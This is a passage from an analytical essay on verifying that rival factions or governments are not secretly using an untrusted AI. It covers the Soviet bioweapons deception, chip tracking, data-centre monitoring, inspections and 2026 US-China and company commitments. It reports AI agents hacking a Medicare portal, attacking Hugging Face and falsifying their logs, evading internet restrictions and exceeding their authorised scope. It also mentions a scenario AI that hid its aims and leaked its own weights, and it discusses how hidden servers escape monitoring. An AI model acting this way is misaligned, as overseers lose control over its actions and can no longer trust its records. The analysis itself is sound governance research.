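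American agencies encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Other parts of the government found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year, around the time Soviet leaders were deciding to expand their own programme.

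Historians of the programme have differed on how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggest that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg wrote that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made around 1971.

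Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over. If so, fear of American cheating was probably sincere among many scientists and officers but less so among the best-informed people, some of whom also had reasons to keep others afraid.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics. Decades of state support for a crank theory of heredity had held the field back. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Both men benefited from a claim that the Americans were developing genetic weapons. Military intelligence was unlikely to contradict them, because it often exaggerated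 American strength to win funding for weapons.

Another reason for the decision, according to Zilinskas, was the good chance of keeping the programme secret. Without inspectors, Soviet leaders could have the weapons and still appear to observe the treaty. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credit and technology, while continuing massive military programmes.

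The evidence is strongest for the part played by Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, but most of it comes from Biopreparat scientists who were not cleared to know how leaders reached the decision. The official papers from that time are still closed, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine what the weapons were for.

The motive affects what might have prevented the cheating. If Soviet leaders feared that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons, convincing proof of American restraint might have stopped them. If they wanted weapons that nobody else had, such proof would only have shown them that they were ahead, and deterring them would have required a credible threat of punishment. Inspections in both countries might have helped in either case, because they could have shown American restraint and revealed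 Soviet violations.

### What the cheating gained

The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, and the programme could not deter an enemy who didn't know it existed. Leitenberg and colleagues conclude that the programme cost billions of roubles and added nothing to the country's security.

This was partly luck. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the weapons were meant for a major war, perhaps to kill survivors of a nuclear exchange or to offset China's larger population. No such war took place, so nobody knows whether the weapons would have given the Soviet Union an advantage.

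Most other members kept to the ban. Iraq, which had signed the Convention but didn't ratify it until 1991, was an exception. It later said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready at the end of 1990. The United States and Britain did not resume making biological weapons even after the defectors told them about Biopreparat. They had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and American officials had concluded in 1969 that biological weapons added little military value, so restraint was the best choice for both countries whatever Moscow did.

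Two factions that could enlist a decisive AI might not be so patient. In the worked example at L = 400, a faction that discovered its rival had secretly enlisted the AI would do better to enlist it too. The faction might also find out too late. Germ weapons don't help their owner until someone releases them, and then the victims fall ill, but an AI could plan campaigns or read intercepted messages for months while the other side noticed only that it was losing.

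### Work that looks permitted

*Dual Use Deception*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, uses *distinguishability* to mean how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a military drone can look just like a civilian one.

Biological weapons work is hard to distinguish from medical research. Soviet scientists worked on vaccines and weapons side by side, often in the same institutes, and grew the same germs for both. At the reserve factories, an inspector might have found only equipment that could also make legal products.

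A pledge not to enlist an untrusted AI would have the same weakness if it allowed research or defensive use. A faction could study the AI's dangers on isolated computers, which would be a sensible precaution but would also prepare the faction to use it. The faction could keep its pledge until it connected the AI to its weapons. A secret AI project might need only a few people, while the Soviet programme needed tens of thousands and still ran for about 17 years before a senior scientist defected.

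If cheating is hard to detect, a clean record builds little trust. In the civil war example, the government's test lowered the rebels' estimate of its restraint to 73%, below the 80% they needed at L = 400. Suppose they then watch for a year and see nothing suspicious, and that an honest government would never cause a false alarm. If a cheating government would escape notice 90% of the time, their estimate rises only to 75%. But even monitoring that would miss cheating half the time would raise it to 84%, which is enough for the rebels to hold back.

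Members of the Convention have tried to add such monitoring. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identified 21 possible measures, and diplomats spent years drafting an inspection agreement. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the Convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but don't expect members to agree on them soon.

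## Checking whether a rival is covertly using an untrusted AI

To check whether its rival is refusing untrusted AI, a faction may have to find out three things: whether the rival is training a large new AI, whether it is running an existing suspect one, and whether its commanders are following a suspect AI's advice. Training is the easiest to detect because it takes so much hardware. Running a copied model takes far less, and an officer can follow its advice without leaving a physical trace.

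### Training, running and advising

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes checks for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Training a leading model is work on that scale and also involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

A faction with a copy of the weights can skip all of that. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Serving millions of customers would take many such servers, but planning one side of a war might not. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and that four of their six main methods would probably miss it.

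Advice is harder still to detect. If an officer asks the AI where to attack, remembers the answer and gives the order by radio, the order sounds like any other. The AI's influence would also be hard to infer from results. Chess websites catch cheats by comparing their moves with a computer's over many games, but a war has fewer comparable decisions and no agreed best move, and a run of good decisions could also come from a new general or a captured codebook. So a faction would have to check whether the AI was running anywhere that enemy commanders could consult it.

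### What governments could verify in five years

The most hopeful conclusion comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They think governments can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to still be limited in five years.

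Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small sites and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed. This makes their conclusion about data centres more convincing, but the conclusion doesn't cover every computer that could run an AI. They note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that exempting weaker hardware would leave a significant share of AI work unregulated.

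Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will exploit that part. Suppose monitors would catch 95% of misuse in the data centres a rival has declared but only 20% in hidden ones. A rival that knows this will run its AI in a hidden data centre, so the chance of catching it is 20%.

### Counting chips and looking for power

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A faction could still cheat by stealing some chips in transit.

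Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Still, about 3.4 million chips outside China belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. If eight chips are enough to run one copy of a model, a thousandth of those chips could run about 420 copies.

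Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At the same rate, eight chips would use about 8 kilowatts, which is no more than an electric shower.

Uppsala University (2026) proposes a global network to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with an inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons. The network might detect a new data centre, but it would struggle to detect a single server on an army base with its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden hardware is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable.

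### Monitoring declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to check what the chips are doing. Some current chips have security features that can prove which program ran without revealing the data it used. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and run it on each other's private data without seeing that data. Harack thinks companies could use this approach at scale today, but the United States or China might well be able to break the current security features if it tried hard. Better features would take years to reach most chips, and a government might not trust chips that its rival had designed.

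Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides could inspect them and add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through it. An auditor could later demand the original data, use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it, and examine it in a secure facility. Harack and colleagues think some external devices could be ready after several months of concentrated work, but Baker and colleagues warn that many verification technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

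In a monitored data centre, checking which model is running may be easier than checking how it was trained. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of a similar monitoring design recommends checking running models and auditing finished ones until training checks are ready. A faction could use such checks to show that its declared data centre was running only an AI that both sides accepted.

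None of this would reveal an undeclared server in a basement, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues exclude from their proposal. Developers could prevent secret copies by encrypting a model's weights from the start so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. But that would be too late for a model like Agent-4, which posted its own weights publicly.

### Inspectors, spies and insiders

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect low-tech methods such as inspection to be critical if governments need verification soon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member has ever demanded one. An AI might be easier to hide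 than a chemical plant, since its operators could erase the drives or carry the server away while inspectors waited at the gate. Two armies at war are also unlikely to let each other search their headquarters.

Whistleblowers can expose covert AI use without new technology, but they need a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to people who reveal secret AI projects, and to their families.

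These incentives work better against large projects. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a project with 300 insiders would have a 95% chance of being exposed that year, while one with five would have a 5% chance. A rate of 1% may be far too high for a secret military project, since Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected.

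Spies can work without the rival's permission. Harack and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to learn a lot about a rival's computing infrastructure, but not to have reliable access to everything its data centres compute. A human source would probably be more useful than a satellite for finding a single server. The only evidence that a general was following the AI's advice might come from an officer who had watched the general consult it. A rebel army without a good spy service might have to rely on reports from a friendly government, which could have reasons to exaggerate.

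### When most alarms are false

Many of these methods produce ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment of chips or an informer's rumour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating. A check catches 80% of cheating, but it also raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the rival is honest. Out of 100 such cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is cheating | 8 | 2 |
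| Rival is honest | 9 | 81 |
| Chance that the rival is cheating | 47% | 2.4% |

At L = 400, where the trust threshold is 80%, the faction would hold back without the check because it thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival is honest. An alarm lowers that figure to 53%, which is below the threshold, so the faction enlists the AI even though more than half of alarms are false. If the faction ran the check every month and the results were independent, an honest rival would have a 72% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year.

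The check could do more harm than good. Without it, the faction holds back and gets 41.9 points on average. With it, the faction averages 44.0 if honest rivals never respond to its mistakes, but only 40.7 if each wrongly accused rival finds out and enlists the AI too.

A greater shared danger would make the faction less likely to act on an alarm. When L is above 630, the trust threshold is below 53%, so the faction would still hold back after an alarm.

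A check that caught only 20% of cheating, which might be more realistic for a hidden server, would not change the faction's decision at L = 400. With the same rate of false alarms, an alarm would lower the estimated chance that the rival was honest from 90% to 82%, and no alarm would raise it to 91%. Both figures are above the threshold, so the faction would hold back either way.

### What a follow-up inspection changes

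Suppose the factions agree to hold a second inspection before either acts on an alarm. If the inspection is as accurate as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's, a clean result raises the chance that the rival is honest from 53% to 84%, just enough for the faction to hold back. If the inspection also finds signs of cheating, the chance that the rival is cheating rises to 88%.

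Out of 100 cases, the faction would now wrongly enlist the AI about once instead of nine times, but it would miss about four cheats instead of two. If the delay didn't lower its score, it would average 43.8 even if wrongly accused rivals retaliated, compared with 41.9 without any checks.

But the delay is risky because the faction must hold back during the inspection while it thinks there is only a 53% chance that its rival is honest. A week's delay might be acceptable if the AI would take months to affect the war, but not if it could win the war in days. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then investigating the suspicious site more closely and, if necessary, using more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, the side under suspicion could switch off its computers until the investigation ended. That would make waiting safer, but only if the suspect AI was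 running on computers the inspectors knew about.

The second inspection also has to use different evidence. If a hospital's new computers caused a suspicious rise in power use, inspectors could correct the mistake by visiting the hospital, whereas reading the same meter again would repeat it. Inspectors would need to be especially careful with digital evidence, which the AI could have faked. Scher suggests using AI to search a developer's code for violations, but warns that inspectors would have to make sure the reviewing AI wasn't sabotaging the search.

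### What a faction may not know about its own AI

An honest faction may still give inspectors a false answer if it doesn't know what its own AI has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

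Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare portal.

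OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

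OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the breach's impact relatively minor. But the Australian government's own systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why.

If one side's AI broke into the other side's computers during a war, the victim would probably assume that someone had ordered it. The AI's owners might sincerely deny this, as OpenAI could have done before its review. An inspection might make matters worse, because inspectors would find proof of the intrusion and the denial would look like a lie.

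A faction could reduce this risk by keeping, and often checking, records that its AI can't alter, perhaps made by devices on its network cables. Ordinary logs might not be enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their logs. The faction would also need a quick way to report an intrusion to its enemy, which would be harder than reporting one to a friendly government. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia after recording the breach.

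## What governments and AI companies have promised so far

No government or AI company appears to have promised to refuse an untrusted AI's help against a rival, so inspectors have no such promise to check. The nearest commitments cover matters such as reporting accidents, delaying a dangerous product or letting outsiders into a laboratory. A rival deciding whether to rely on a commitment would want to know whether it sets a clear limit, whether it still applies if the other side breaks it, whether anyone can check it and what consequences a breach would have.

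The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is one of the promises closest to addressing this problem. It says armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, and it deals only with AIs that visibly misbehave, so an army would have no occasion to switch off one that hid its aims, like Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario.

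### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The protocol might stop an escaped AI from reaching a rebel army, but either government could follow it and still use that AI against the other.

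The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both accounts describe the talks as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both include a channel for communicating about incidents.

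The White House currently uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If it ever gave the term its usual, narrower meaning, the difference in names could matter, because a government could then decline to report a break-in by an ordinary AI agent.

Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA had different views on what might count as an incident. Paul Triolo thinks an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an AI agent broke into an American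 or Chinese government website the way OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the break-in would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received.

### A hotline without limits

The agreement does not restrict either country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks therefore classes it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Semafor reports that even a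 modest dialogue has opponents in Washington, some of whom think it could backfire.

Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a related system to cover cyber crises. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, but Russia had interfered deliberately, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. In 2023, the year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information that a European agreement called for. These measures seem to work best when both sides fear an accident, and less well once one side has decided to act.

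A hotline could still have helped the two sides in the civil war example. The rebels' trust in the government fell from 90% to 73% when they learned that it had tested the AI. Suppose the government had told them about the test beforehand. Suppose also that governments announce such tests 90% of the time if they plan restraint and half the time if they plan to enlist the AI. The rebels' trust would then have been 83%, above their 80% threshold at L = 400, so they would have held back.

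The same habit would make an unannounced test more alarming. If the rebels had learned of one from an informer, their trust would have dropped to 35%. War on the Rocks makes a similar point, that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning. But if deceitful governments announced their tests as often as honest ones, the rebels would learn nothing from an announcement and their trust would stay at 73%.

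A channel also helps only if officials think to use it. War on the Rocks mentions a false intelligence report, written by AI, that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A call to Beijing might have exposed the error, but only if someone in Washington had doubted the report enough to call.

### What November produced

The channel was still unfinished in November. Sputnik reported on 11 November that Bessent had said in a speech the two countries were establishing it, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that they still had to settle the details.

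Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On his return, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

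Bessent's claim that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation is no firmer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for human control of AI. The article does not say the two men agreed to it, and it mentions no limit on military use.

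Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether it took place is unconfirmed, and neither government is known to have announced results. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

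In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri thinks the US and Chinese governments should go further and next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. Such rules could keep a suspect AI out of use, whereas an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

### Promises to stop, and their exceptions

AI companies have been more specific than governments about when they would stop competing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Such promises are rare, but this one left OpenAI to decide whether a rival fit that description.

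At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. The promise made no exception for competitors' actions, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

Other policies made exceptions for rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning resembles Tan's argument that one company's caution does little to reduce a danger somebody else has already created.

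Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

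Anthropic's condition for pausing depends on how far ahead it is, unlike the reciprocity clauses that countries attached to the Geneva Protocol, which depended on how the enemy behaved. If two companies are level and each is willing to stop if the other does, a reciprocity clause lets both stop. But if each will pause only with a significant lead, neither stops, because neither has one. Such a policy therefore restrains companies less the closer the race is, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

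The policy is easier to defend if the competitor would carry on regardless, because a careful company that stopped alone might let a less careful one finish first. But every company can believe it is the careful one, as in Tan's account of the saviour premium.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these written policies legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. But a company can withdraw a commitment without penalty if it publishes the revised framework and explains the change.

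### A step that a rival matched

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to control the pace of development. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, coordinate on pace, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

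Altman's reply fits an assurance game, since one side's move made it easier for the other to follow. But inviting evaluators in is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and refusing would have made Altman look bad. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, posted "Dario is right" but did not make the same commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

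The second step would be a better test because each company would lose sales and prestige by taking it. It would also be harder to arrange, since American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Embedded evaluators could make such an agreement more credible because they could see whether a company was keeping to it.

An agreement among American companies would still leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei and Altman published further calls for caution on 30 November. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong then rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He would accept safety standards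 and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. That is close to a limit on untrusted AI, and Beijing may accept it more readily than a general slowdown. However, Gao cannot commit the Chinese government to it.

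### A model that OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI held back more than its rivals did, without a promise from any of them. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Earlier that month, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI had said it would pause most other work with its most capable models.

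This is probably the clearest case so far of a company declining to release an AI that it had reason to distrust. Rivals announced no matching step, but what they did may have mattered less because much of the risk fell on OpenAI itself. If the model had broken into a customer's systems, OpenAI could have faced lawsuits, investigations and lost business, whatever other companies had released. As in the worked example, holding back can be the better choice whatever a rival does, if going ahead would bring a large enough loss on that side alone.

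Like the navies that gave up privateers, OpenAI had a substitute, since it could keep selling its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can see that OpenAI has not released the newer model, but they can't easily tell whether its own staff are using it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

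The accord covers how a company supervises its AI but not what anyone may use the AI for, so a company could comply fully and still supply a suspect AI to an army. A company that broke the accord might lose customers or government contracts, but no court could order it to comply.

| Commitment | Is the line clear? | Does it depend on rivals? | Who can check? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
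| US–China incident channel | No, "incident" has no definition | Both take part, with no stated remedy if one hides an incident | Nobody | None stated |
| Anthropic's 2026 pause policy | Only by the company's own judgement | Yes, on its lead over them | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation, and possibly a fine |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly | Anthropic's doesn't, and OpenAI's followed it | The evaluators | Reputation |
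| White House accord | On procedures, but not on use | Six American companies signed together | An external auditor | Reputation |

### How far companies resemble warring factions

A company that delays a model may lose a few months' sales, but it can compete again with the next one. It gives up little by holding back, like the faction offered a weak AI in the earlier example. Rival armies face a far greater temptation to enlist an untrusted AI when it could decide the war and the loser might be killed or exiled.

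Courts, customers and insurers can also punish companies for recklessness, and a government could turn their voluntary promises into law. Two factions in a civil war have no such government above them because they are fighting over who will govern, and no authority sits above the United States and China either.

The company cases are most informative about peacetime. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that competition can weaken a promise even when nobody's survival is at stake, and a war would presumably make promises harder to keep. Altman's reply to Amodei gives less reason for hope about a war. Evaluators inside OpenAI gave Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI, but an army that let enemy inspectors into its headquarters could lose the next battle as a result.
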